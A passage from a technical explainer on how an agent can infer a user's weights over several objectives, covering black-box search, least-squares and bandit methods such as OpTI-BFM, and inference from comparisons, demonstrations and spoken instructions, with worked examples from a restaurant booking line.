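The search itself may also have failed. The Mario agent samples its moves from learned probabilities, so the same weights can score differently from one run to the next. A score of only small time penalties may differ between policies by less than that noise. All five weights in the time game lie between 0.14 and 0.25, as we would expect if the search began at equal weights and hardly changed them.

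To separate these causes, the researchers could run the policy with the true one-hot weights and compare its score with the score at the inferred weights. If the true weights scored higher, the search had stopped before finding the best weights. If they scored lower, the network's policy for those weights was poor. Equal scores would point to a tie. Yang and colleagues report only the weights, so their results don't show which cause was responsible. They also don't show how well the agent served each user, which could be better than the weights suggest.

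### The ordinary game score

Yang and colleagues also ran the search on the game's ordinary score. After 100 episodes, the agent put a weight of 0.37 on forward progress and 0.23 on time, leaving 0.40 for life, coins and enemies together. They note that this fits how people usually play, trying to get Mario to the flag within the time limit and collect the bonus for finishing the stage.

This result is hard to assess because the ordinary score has no known true weights. The bonus for finishing isn't one of the five objectives, so there may be no weights that reproduce the score exactly. The weight for time is especially weak evidence of whether time matters, because the search gave time 0.23 here and 0.22 in the game where only time counted. The weight for progress is stronger evidence, since it is well above the 0.20 and 0.22 that progress received in the time and life games, where progress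 didn't count.

We also don't know whether these weights were useful, because Yang and colleagues don't report the agent's score with them or how it compared with the score at equal weights.

### What the tests leave out

Every user with known weights in these tests cared about exactly one objective, so to succeed, the search only had to find that objective and raise its weight. For a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent would have to work out how much each objective matters relative to the other. The method was meant for this problem, but the inference tests did not include the booking line, where most callers would want both a short call and a table.

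Yang and colleagues average their main training comparisons over five independent runs, but they report only one set of inferred weights for each user, with no measure of spread. If a second search in the enemies game had put enemies first, or a second search in the life game had not put life first, the count of three out of five would change. With so few games, that would change how the result is interpreted.

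The researchers computed all the scores from the hidden weights, without error and on the scale the formula assumes, so no person gave any of them. A caller who rated 15 calls would be less consistent, and the failed call shows how easily one unusual score can reverse the direction of the search. One hundred ratings would also be a lot to ask of someone who only wants to book a table.

Yang and colleagues compare two networks but test only one way of searching for the weights. A conference reviewer called the recovery of weights the paper's "least well-studied contribution" and was unsure whether the Gaussian assumption made sense. The reviewer suggested Bayesian optimisation, which models how the score depends on the weights and uses that model to choose which weights to try next. The paper also lacks a comparison with a simpler method, least squares. With the vector return of each run,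 or its network's prediction of it, the agent could fit the weights to the scores directly.

### A later search that starts from a better guess

Sikchi and colleagues tested a similar search on a much larger scale. Their agents, some of which are forward-backward agents, take an input vector z that selects a policy and typically has hundreds of entries. LoLA, one of their two methods, keeps the policy network fixed and searches over z using a Gaussian with a moving mean and constant spread, much like the 2019 search.

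LoLA needs few episodes partly because it starts with a z estimated by regression from the reward function, which the agent knows in this setting. It also cuts each run short and uses the pre-trained network to estimate the rest of the score. However, the agent must be able to return to earlier states and try again from there, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a caller on the phone.

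The researchers used 64 tasks, four kinds of pre-trained agent and five random seeds per experiment. Their two methods improved on the starting policies by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. LoLA also avoided the early drop in performance that is common in fine-tuning.

These gains come from moving z away from the value that regression gave as the best match for the reward. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the room for improvement to errors in training, in the learned features and in the regression step. A higher score can come with a worse estimate of what the user wants, as with the patient caller for whom the network performed badly.

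## Finding the weights by regression

An agent that knows each run's vector return can do much better than the 2019 search, because each score then gives a linear equation in the user's weights. On the booking line, the agent can work out the return by counting its turns and checking whether it made a booking. In other settings, it may have to rely on its network's prediction of the return.

### Solving for the weights

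If run i has the return Gᵢ, its score is yᵢ = w · Gᵢ. With m objectives there are m unknown weights, and the agent can find them from m runs if the scores contain no errors and the returns are linearly independent, meaning that no return is a weighted sum of the others. If the weights sum to one and the user scores on the scale the formula assumes, the sum already gives one equation, so m − 1 runs are usually enough. However, a run that earns the same amount on every objective adds no information, because its score is that amount whatever the weights are.

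The patient caller has a weight of 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on success, so a successful eight-turn call scores 0.3 × (−8) + 0.7 × 20 = 11.6. If the weights must sum to one, the agent can solve 20 − 28b = 11.6 for the brevity weight b and get 0.3 from this single call. Without that constraint, weights of 0.8 and 0.9 fit the score equally well, and the agent needs a second call. A successful nine-turn call scores 11.3, so the extra turn lowers the score by 0.3, which is the brevity weight.

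An agent of this kind would have found the 2019 tests easy because their scores were error-free. It could have calculated all the Fruit Tree weights exactly from five or six suitable fruits, and in Super Mario five independent runs could have replaced 100 episodes of searching. The comparison slightly favors regression, because Yang and colleagues gave the search only the scores.

Regression can also handle a caller who uses a different scale. If the caller halves every score, the agent can drop the assumption that the weights sum to 1, find weights of 0.15 and 0.35, and divide each by their total to recover 0.3 and 0.7. If the caller also adds a constant, such as five marks for a call of no value, the agent needs one more run because the constant is another unknown.

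### Least squares and ridge regression

Scores from people contain errors, so the equations will usually conflict. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and the predicted ones. Let X be the table of returns, with one row per run, and y the list of scores. The estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate is right on average, and the covariance of its errors is

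σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹

The square roots of the diagonal entries are the typical errors in the individual weights. The formula contains the returns but not the scores, so an agent that can predict a run's return can work out how informative the run would be before anyone scores it.

The inverse in these formulas doesn't exist until the agent has seen m independent returns. Ridge regression avoids this problem by penalising large weights:

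ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The agent has an estimate from the first run, but the penalty pulls it towards zero.

*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) applies regression to a problem very like the caller's. In its example, hotel guests rate the price, location, environment and amenities separately and then give an overall rating. The agent infers each guest's weights from how the overall rating relates to the separate ones. The paper also lets the weights vary at random from one occasion to the next, which makes some scores noisier than others. If a caller's weight on brevity shifts by 0.1, the score of a failed 25-turn call changes by 2.5, but that of a failed three-turn call changes by only 0.3. The method therefore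 gives each observation influence in proportion to one over the squared length of its reward vector.

### Why varied runs matter more than many runs

Suppose the caller's scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent doesn't assume that the weights sum to one. The agent already has one score, from a successful eight-turn call. The table gives the typical error in each weight after a second call. The Cambridge line allows calls of up to 25 turns.

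| Second call | Return | Error in brevity weight | Error in success weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine turns, booking | (−9, 20) | 2.83 | 1.20 |
| Three turns, booking | (−3, 20) | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Eleven turns, no booking | (−11, 0) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 25 turns, no booking | (−25, 0) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The nine-turn call is nearly useless for estimating the penalty per turn. It is one turn longer than the eight-turn call, which changes the score by only 0.3 points, while the difference between the two scores has an error of 2.83. The score of the failed 25-turn call is 25 times the penalty plus noise, so dividing it by 25 estimates the penalty with an error of 2/25, or 0.08. To get the same precision from the eight-turn and nine-turn calls, the agent would need 1,250 of each.

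Knowing the weights' scale helps about as much as adding the best second call. If the weights sum to one, the eight-turn call alone gives b with an error of 2/28, or about 0.07.

Ridge regression can't make up for a poor choice of calls. For the eight-turn and nine-turn successes, a penalty of λ = 1 reduces the random error in the brevity weight from 2.83 to 0.84. But it also moves the average estimate from 0.3 to −0.06, which would mean the caller slightly prefers long calls. If the failed 25-turn call replaces the nine-turn one, the same penalty changes each weight by at most about 0.002.

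Using predicted returns adds another error. Short returns (−5, 14) on average, but each five-turn call returns either (−5, 20) or (−5, 0). An agent that used the average for every call would treat the effect of success or failure on the score as noise. For this caller, that noise has a standard deviation of 6.4, more than three times the error in the scores themselves.

### Choosing the next run

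The most informative call in the table is also the worst for the caller, who would score it −7.5, compared with an average of 10.0 for Thorough. To keep regret low, an agent has to serve the user while it learns. Researchers study this conflict between learning and serving in the linear bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options. Each option's average payoff is a weighted sum of known quantities, but the learner doesn't know the weights.

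The conflict arises only because the weights are hidden. Cao, Shi and Shroff also consider users who state their weights after every choice. Those statements are equally informative whatever the agent chose, so the agent has no reason to experiment to learn the weights. When it has to infer the weights from overall ratings, its choices determine what it can learn, so their method adds a bonus for choices that would improve the estimate.

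To judge what it still has to learn, the agent can keep a confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimate that probably contains the true weights. With V = XᵀX + λI, the ellipsoid consists of all w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ β²

The uncertainty about the weights is small in directions that the runs have covered well and large in the others. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a simple case in which the features are regions of a map and the agent is in one region at a time. Apart from the λ, V is then a list of the number of visits to each region, and the uncertainty about a region's value shrinks as its count rises.

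The radius β needs some care, because the agent chooses later runs in the light of earlier scores, so the data points are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that allows for this. It leads to the radius

β = √λ S + σ √(log(det V / λᵐ) + 2 log(1/δ))

where S is an upper limit on the length of w and det V is the determinant of V. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid then contains the true weights after every run, however many there are. This makes it wide. After the eight-turn success and the 25-turn failure, with λ = 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the range for the brevity weight is the estimate plus or minus 0.38. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for two calls fixed in advance would be plus or minus 0.16.

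An optimistic agent values each policy at the highest score that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it, and runs the policy with the highest such value. If ψ is the policy's predicted return, this value is

ψ · ŵ + β √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The first term is the estimated score and the second is a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a user puts 0.3 on protein and 0.7 on water, and a small fruit tree has two fruits. The agent has tried the protein-rich fruit once and received a score of 0.484. With λ = 1 and β = 1, its calculation is:

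| Fruit | (Protein, water) | Estimated score | Margin | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-rich, tried once | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.242 | 0.707 | 0.949 |
| Water-rich, untried | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.130 | 0.925 | 1.055 |

The optimistic agent tries the water-rich fruit, which scores 0.756, and prefers it from then on. An agent that followed only its estimate would keep picking the protein-rich fruit, get the same equation each time, and never discover that the water-rich fruit is better. An optimistic agent with β = 0.1 would do the same, because its margins would be too small to change the ranking. On the booking line, an agent that follows its estimate is less likely to get stuck, because the same policy sometimes secures a booking and sometimes doesn't, and those two returns are linearly independent.

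Thompson sampling is a simpler alternative. The agent draws one set of weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on ŵ, with a spread given by V⁻¹, and acts as if they were correct. In the example, it would choose the water-rich fruit about 45 per cent of the time, and its choices would become more consistent as the distribution narrowed. The algorithm in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) widens the distribution by a factor that grows with the number of weights and, slowly, with the number of trials.

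Both methods have guarantees for linear bandits. For d unknown weights, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound an optimistic learner's total regret after T choices at order d√T, ignoring logarithms. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) prove a bound of order d√d√T for Thompson sampling. The extra factor of √d is about 1.4 for the two weights on the booking line and about 7 for 50 weights.

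### How OpTI-BFM works

In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) apply optimism to an agent that already has a policy for every set of weights. They call such an agent a behaviour foundation model, and forward-backward agents are one kind. The usual way to give such an agent a task is to label a large set of recorded states with rewards and run a regression. Their method, OpTI-BFM, instead collects the labels while the agent acts.

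At the start the agent has no data, so its estimate is zero and V = λI. It then repeats the following cycle at every step:

1. It draws 128 candidate sets of weights from an ellipsoid around the current estimate.
2. For each candidate, it uses its successor features to predict the feature totals that the matching policy would collect from the current state.
3. It computes the optimistic value of each candidate from those totals and picks the highest.
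4. It takes one action from the chosen policy.
5. It observes the features of the new step and the score for that step.
6. It adds both to the regression and updates the estimate and the ellipsoid.

The agent predicts future totals to choose a policy. It fits the weights to features it has observed, so a poor prediction may lead it to choose a bad policy but does not put a false equation into the regression.

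The candidates come from the ellipsoid. A well-trained policy for weights w should be the best one when w is correct, so there is little point in trying policies for weights that the evidence has ruled out. The whole cycle takes under four milliseconds per step, about five times as long as running the policy alone. In a Thompson sampling version, the agent uses a single random draw instead of comparing candidates.

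In the experiments, the agent has 50 features that it learned with the forward-backward method. The weights have no names and can be negative, so they describe a reward function but not priorities a user would recognise. The same regression would estimate a user's preference weights if the features were the designer's listed objectives.

Bagot and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm, which they call USF-UCB. They point out a limit of both methods: the agent explores only as far as its features require. In their grid world, where the features are regions, the agent has no reason to visit the far corner of a region it has already entered. Likewise, an agent on the booking line would vary the length and success of its calls but not its manners.

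### What the regret bound covers

Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected total regret of OpTI-BFM over n episodes is at most of order d√n, ignoring logarithms. The argument has four steps:

1. With high probability, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every episode.
2. When it does, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. The regret in that episode is therefore no more than the chosen policy's optimistic value minus its true value, which is at most twice the margin for uncertainty.
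3. Running a policy narrows the ellipsoid in the directions that the policy's features cover, so the agent can't stay very uncertain about policies it keeps running. Over n episodes, the squares of the uncertainties, before multiplying by β, add up to no more than about d log n.
4. The uncertainties themselves then add up to at most about √(dn), and β grows roughly as √d. Their product is d√n.

The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls as d/√n, so four times as many episodes halve it. With d = 50 and five episodes, d/√n is about 22, ignoring the constants the formula leaves out, so the bound can't explain success within five episodes. It would become useful much sooner for the booking line, which has only two weights.

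The proof assumes that (1) the successor features are exact and every policy is optimal for its own weights, (2) the score is a weighted sum of the features plus independent errors that average zero, (3) the agent always finds the candidate with the highest optimistic value, and (4) the weights and features are bounded in size. It covers only a slower version of the method, which keeps one policy for a whole episode. Without assumptions 1 and 2, Rupf and colleagues obtain a weaker bound with extra terms that grow at least in proportion to the number of episodes. The agent may then keep losing a similar amount in every episode, however long it learns.

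In practice they used fixed values of β instead of the theoretical radius. They tried three, from 0.001 to 1, and for each simulated body reported the one with the highest total return. They found the method robust to this choice, but an agent with a new user has no such results for choosing β.

### Scoring steps or whole runs

OpTI-BFM needs a score for every step, whereas a caller would more naturally rate the whole call. Rupf and colleagues prove that regression on step scores is at least as efficient as regression on whole-run scores, up to a constant. Let φₜ be the features at step t of a run of H steps. For any direction x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

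(Σ γᵗ x · φₜ)² ≤ c (Σ (x · φₜ)²), where c = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ²⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾

The left side is what one whole-run score contributes to V in the direction x, and the sum on the right is what the step scores contribute. The uncertainty from step scores is therefore at most √c times the uncertainty from whole-run scores. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in the experiments, √c is about 5 for long runs.

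The constant matters when the scores come from people. Suppose the caller rates each turn of a failed 25-turn call with an error of 2. Together, the 25 ratings estimate the brevity weight with an error of 2/√25, or 0.4. A single rating of the whole call, also with an error of 2, estimates the weight with an error of 0.08. That is five times smaller, the worst case for turn ratings that the inequality allows without discounting. If the whole-call score is instead the sum of 25 noisy turn ratings, its error is 10, and both methods estimate the weight with an error of 0.4. The proof thus supports using step scores when errors accumulate over a run, as they do if a sensor or a program scores each step, but the error in a person's overall impression may not accumulate that way.

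Step scores are more useful than a single overall score when the steps differ. In a successful eight-turn call, the first seven turns each return (−1, 0) and the last returns (−1, 20). Rating the turns separately gives the agent enough equations to find both weights from this one call without assuming that they sum to one, which a single rating of the whole call can't do.

### Results in simulation

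Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on a simulated two-legged walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, with four tasks for each and three training seeds. They compared it with an oracle that used the same policies but got its weights by regression on 50,000 labelled states. OpTI-BFM matched the oracle on all the tasks within five episodes. The Thompson sampling version was clearly slower on the cheetah. Versions that changed policy only between episodes, including the one the proof covers, also improved more slowly but eventually caught up.

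LoLA, the black-box search by Sikchi and colleagues, made slower progress. In this test it started from an uninformed guess and could not return to earlier states, so it lacked both of its usual advantages. It also did not use the features of each step, so the difference in progress reflects that extra information as well as the use of regression.

Rupf and colleagues also tested how informative the agent's experience was. They fitted weights by ordinary least squares to the first steps that each method collected and measured how well the resulting policy performed. Data from OpTI-BFM gave better policies than data collected by randomly chosen policies. It also tended to be more efficient than data from an explorer that sought novelty regardless of the task. For all of these results, the researchers report how well the policies scored but not how close the estimated weights came to the true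 ones.

Bagot and colleagues measured both on a much smaller problem. Their grid had 81 squares and nine features, and the scores had errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over ten random sets of weights, the estimates came very close to the true weights, and the agent was acting optimally after about 100 to 150 scored steps. They set β by hand, starting at 1 and lowering it to zero by step 150.

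Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that when no weights reproduce the scores exactly, least squares fits the many ordinary states at the expense of the few with high rewards, which matter most to the policy. They start from the least-squares weights and adjust them to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states. On nine maze and object-handling tasks, averaged over five kinds of learned features, this raised the success rate from 28.7 to 35.1 per cent. LoLA reached 27.7 per cent after 20 scored episodes, slightly less than plain least squares.

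Tu and colleagues also varied the number of features in one maze while keeping the number of labelled states fixed. Least squares succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts with 50 features and 9 per cent with 500. One likely reason is that it had to estimate ten times as many weights from the same data, although the learned features also changed. Using a short list of directly measured objectives avoids much of this difficulty.

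### Few episodes, many judgements

Each episode in the OpTI-BFM tests lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent received a score at every step, so five episodes gave it about 5,000 scores. That is a tenth of what the oracle used. A program can easily compute that many rewards, but no caller would give 5,000 ratings. The 15 episodes of the Fruit Tree search gave only 15 informative scores, because the only reward comes with the fruit.

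Rupf and colleagues reduced the number by letting the agent decide when to ask. It requests a score only if the step would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount, which it measures as

log(1 + φᵀ V⁻¹ φ)

The same formula works for whole calls, with the call's return in place of φ. After one successful eight-turn call, with λ = 1, the gain is 0.7 for another call just like it, 1.1 for a nine-turn success and 6.3 for a failed 25-turn call. With a threshold of 2, the agent would ask the caller to rate only the failed call. In the experiments, asking selectively cut the number of scores to about a tenth on the easier tasks with no loss of performance, though with a stricter threshold the agent needed more episodes to collect a given number of scores.

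Noisy scores raise the number again. Rupf and colleagues added random errors to rewards between −1 and 1, and the agent learned more slowly as the errors grew. When the errors had a standard deviation of 10, the agent still learned slowly after they had adjusted β to help.

Most of the 5,000 scores were used for a problem with 50 unknown weights and for controlling a moving body. The booking line has only one unknown weight if the caller's scale is known. Fifteen ratings of calls like the eight-turn success, with errors of 2 in each rating, would give b to within about 0.02, provided the errors were independent and the caller scored by the formula.

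## Using comparisons, demonstrations or instructions instead of scores

Regression needs scores that mean the same thing from one run to the next, and people find such scores hard to give. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) call numbers an unnatural way to express a preference, since nobody says they like a film "0.4 much". They cite Forgas (1995) on judgement and Sirakaya, Petrick and Choi (2004) on how people evaluate tourism products for the point that ratings can also change with a person's mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather. They add that people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer, and cite Kingsley (2006) for the claim that such comparisons are typically more consistent over time.

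Comparisons also avoid some errors that affect scores. If a good mood adds two points to every call's score, the order of the scores stays the same. A caller who gives marks out of ten, instead of using the formula's scale, can still give valid comparisons. However, Zintgraf and colleagues did not test scores against comparisons, so their case for comparisons relies on the papers they cite.

### What a comparison leaves out

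On the booking line, one accurate score gives the brevity weight b, but a comparison shows only whether b is above or below a threshold, which the agent can choose. Suppose the agent offers a service that takes n more turns on average but earns k more points for success. The caller gains (1 − b)k and loses bn, so they should accept if b is below k/(n + k). A booking is worth 20 points, so raising the success rate by five percentage points is worth one point. The table shows how a caller with b = 0.3 would answer if the agent always put the threshold in the middle of the remaining range.

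| Extra turns | Extra success (percentage points) | Threshold | Answer | Remaining range for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | Accept | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.25 | Refuse | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.375 | Accept | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.3125 | Accept | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Every answer halves the range, so after seven it is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. Six answers could not guarantee a range below 0.01, because they can distinguish only 64 cases.

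This works only if the caller never answers wrongly, since after one wrong answer the agent discards the half of the range that contains the true weight. If the caller instead chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward), they would accept the first offer only 60 per cent of the time, because it gains them just 0.4 points. An offer of ten extra turns for 50 percentage points has the same threshold but gains them 4 points, so they would accept it 98 per cent of the time. The agent should therefore ask about large differences. Even so, the answers become less reliable as the range narrows, because each new offer is closer to a tie. The caller would accept the fourth offer only 55 per cent of the time.

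### Why single runs can mislead

These offers describe averages. The agent would learn less by asking the caller to compare two recorded calls. If both calls succeeded, or both failed, anyone who values brevity prefers the shorter one, whatever their b. The only informative pair is a failed call and a longer successful one. Even if a call can fail after one turn, the two calls differ by at most 24 turns, so the lowest threshold is 20/(24 + 20), or about 0.45. Comparisons of single calls therefore can't distinguish a caller with b = 0.3 from one with b = 0.1.

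Single runs can also misrepresent a policy. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe one policy that produces both good and bad runs and another that always produces mediocre ones. Comparing one run of each doesn't show which policy the user would prefer. On the booking line, the caller with b = 0.3 gives Thorough a higher average score than Short, 10.0 against 8.3. But they score a successful Short call at 12.5 and a successful Thorough call at only 10.7. If they heard one random call of each kind, they would prefer the Short call 71.5 per cent of the time. An agent that counted these votes would wrongly choose Short, and more votes would increase its confidence in that choice.

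Shao and colleagues ask the user to compare whole policies. Nobody could judge a policy from a long list of states and actions, so the agent describes it with a few runs and their probabilities. The policy Short, for example, is described as a five-turn booking with probability 0.7 and a five-turn failure with probability 0.3. With k objectives, k + 1 runs are enough to reproduce a policy's average return exactly, and the paper gives an efficient way to find them. A small random sample would be simpler, but it might leave out a rare crash that matters a lot to a cautious user.

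### Solving for the weights from comparisons

With more than two objectives, the agent has to organise its questions. Shao and colleagues assume the agent knows how the environment responds to every action, so it can calculate the best policy for any weights and that policy's average return. They also assume rewards are never negative and the user can always choose to do nothing, for a return of zero. When comparing two policies, the user prefers one if its value is higher by more than a small amount ε, and otherwise calls them indistinguishable.

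The algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent calculates the best policy for each objective on its own and asks the user to compare these policies. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. It finds more policies, so that all the returns are linearly independent. Each time, it picks the policy whose return reaches furthest in a direction the earlier returns don't cover. It doesn't need the user for this step.
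3. It estimates the value of each of these policies as a multiple of the benchmark's. To do so, it offers the benchmark with some probability and nothing otherwise, and adjusts the probability until the user can't tell this gamble from the other policy. If the other policy is worth more than the benchmark, the agent makes that policy the gamble instead.
4. It writes the ratios as linear equations and solves them for w.

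Suppose a user again puts 0.3 on protein and 0.7 on water, and the two fruits are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The user prefers the water-rich fruit, which becomes the benchmark. It is worth 0.756 to them and the protein-rich fruit 0.484, but the agent doesn't see these numbers. When the agent offers a 50 per cent chance of the water-rich fruit, the user would rather have the protein-rich one for certain. At 75 per cent, the user prefers the gamble. At 62.5 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.4725, and if ε is 0.02, the user can't tell the difference. The agent then solves

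0.625 × (0.28w₁ + 0.96w₂) = 0.96w₁ + 0.28w₂

and gets weights of 0.29 and 0.71.

The choice of benchmark matters because the agent can't measure ratios accurately against a policy that is worth almost nothing to the user. One of the single-objective policies must be worth at least 1/k of the best possible value, so the winner of step 1 is a safe benchmark if ε is small. Those policies can't always serve as the full set in step 2, because their returns may be linearly dependent.

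Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives. This bound grows only slightly faster than k itself. With ε = 0.01, going from three objectives to six multiplies it by about 2.2. For a second user, the agent repeats the comparisons but can reuse most of its calculations.

The guarantee is weaker. In the better of two versions, the user's loss compared with their best policy is at most of order k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). To halve this bound, the user would have to notice differences one-eighth as large, and asking more questions doesn't help once they can't tell the options apart. The paper leaves open whether a better bound exists.

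If the agent doesn't know the environment, it can learn a model first, but errors in the model will add to the loss. The proof also assumes that users make no mistakes larger than ε and value a gamble at its expected reward. A user who dislikes gambles would need a higher chance of the water-rich fruit before accepting one, so the agent would overestimate the weight on protein.

### How comparisons work with people

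Zintgraf and colleagues tested three kinds of question on 50 people recruited online. The participants compared job offers that differed in salary, days worked from home and length of probation, with one minute for each kind of question. They answered about 15 questions a minute when choosing between two offers, but only eight to ten when placing each new offer in a ranking or sorting the offers into groups. All three methods led to jobs of similar value, and ranking was the most popular. A ranking takes more effort per answer but is more informative, since a ranking of ten offers implies all 45 comparisons between them.

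The participants followed a written description of what to value, so the researchers could measure success but couldn't tell whether the method finds people's own preferences. In a smaller test, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to choose among 75 traffic-control settings with 11 objectives. They stopped after 20 and 22 questions when comparing pairs, and after 8 and 12 when ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs. Their preferences may have differed, so this doesn't show which method was more accurate.

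In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) inferred weights for a robot that searches simulated houses for an object. Its five objectives are to finish quickly, take a direct path, explore the house, look at many objects and avoid collisions. The researchers trained one policy on random weights, then kept it fixed. They collected feedback from people for five scenarios, such as a search at midnight that must not wake a child. For comparisons, they again assumed that people choose each run with a probability proportional to exp(score), and picked the weights that made the answers most probable.

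They also tried showing people two groups of runs at a time and asking which group they preferred. The agent produced each group with weights from a different region, then discarded the region whose group was not chosen.

The table gives the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts. A similarity of 1 means the proportions are the same. For the win rate, people saw a scenario with two runs, one meant for that scenario and one meant for another, and chose the more suitable run. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

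| Feedback | Runs watched | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 500 comparisons of single runs | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One demonstration | 0 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| One instruction to ChatGPT | 0 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

These similarities are less impressive than they look, because a guess of equal weights would score 0.707 if the experts put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, as several of the paper's example answers do.

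By that standard, 50 comparisons of single runs did worse than guessing. The inferred weights were also extremely uneven. Their inequality index was 0.8, the value an ordinary Gini index has when one of five objectives takes all the weight. The weights were probably this uneven because the logarithm of an answer's probability is almost linear in w when two runs earn similar returns, and a linear function is highest at a corner of the range. With few answers, the estimate therefore tends to put all the weight on one objective.

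Group comparisons did far better with the same 100 runs. They required fewer answers from users but no less viewing time. The paper's analysis suggests groups of about five for a reliable answer, but asking more questions about smaller groups worked better in the experiment.

### Inferring weights from demonstrations

With a demonstration, Hwang and colleagues look for the weights under which the trained policy would most probably have acted as the person did. They choose w to maximise

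log π(a₁ | s₁; w) + log π(a₂ | s₂; w) + …

where π(a | s; w) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s when its input is w. The agent adjusts only the five weights, starting from several initial guesses and averaging the results.

Suppose the policy on the booking line asks a clarifying question with probability 0.8 when b = 0.3 and with probability 0.3 when b = 0.6. A person takes over the line and asks it the first three times but not the fourth. The probability of doing this is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 for b = 0.3 and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 for b = 0.6, so the demonstration favours the lower weight by about five to one. The calculation compares the person with the trained policy, so it can go wrong if training was poor for some weights or if the person does things the policy would never do.

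In the robot experiment, inferring weights from one demonstration scored 0.707, the same as guessing equal weights. The inferred weights were among the most even of any method, so the agent may have learned little from the demonstration. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several similar sets of weights could have produced the same demonstration.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer a bell-shaped distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. Their agent learns only from recorded data. It starts with a distribution based on the weights associated with its training runs, then adjusts the centre and width to favour weights under which the demonstrated actions are probable and its own value predictions fit the demonstrated rewards.

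By default, the agent infers the user's weights from 128 steps taken from two demonstrated runs. In robot tasks with two objectives, the inferred weights closely followed the true ones, and the resulting policies scored about as well as policies given the true weights. With only 16 steps, the results were worse, but the agent still adapted its behaviour to different demonstrations. Lin and colleagues also tried retraining a network on the demonstrations, but this barely changed its behaviour, evidently because a few steps are enough to set two weights but too few to retrain a whole network.

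The agent can also use the width of the distribution to be cautious. If a demonstration respects an unstated safety limit, the agent treats the safety cost as another objective with an unknown weight. It then sets that weight about half a standard deviation above the average estimate, so it favors safety when the evidence is unclear.

The demonstrations came from trained policies, which behave much as the agent's own policy would with the right weights. Human demonstrations are likely to be harder to match.

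### Instructions in words

A spoken or written instruction takes the user least time. Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT descriptions of the task and the objectives and asked it to turn each instruction into five weights. Its weights were most similar to the experts' when it reasoned step by step, with a similarity of 0.614. Adding six worked examples lowered this to 0.482. ChatGPT's best weights were further from the experts' than those inferred from a demonstration, but the runs they produced won 60 per cent of the human comparisons, more than the demonstration-based runs did.

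The prompt tells ChatGPT to give the most important objective a much higher weight than the least important one, but it doesn't say what units the objectives are measured in. The robot loses 0.01 for each step and gains 0.1 for each new place it visits, and without such figures nobody could work out how many steps the weights trade for one new place. ChatGPT is only turning "matters most" into a number such as 0.6. The test used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models may read instructions better, but they would also need the units.

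### Learning the objectives as well

Two recent methods learn the objectives themselves from comparisons, so nobody has to supply a formula for something like courtesy.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) addresses the reverse problem, in which the agent knows the weights and must learn the rewards. A teacher compares two stretches of behaviour under given weights, and the agent learns the vector rewards that best explain the teacher's answers. It then trains a policy on those rewards with envelope Q-learning. On benchmark tasks, this policy did about as well as one trained on the true rewards, and it did better on an energy-storage task and a highway-driving task.

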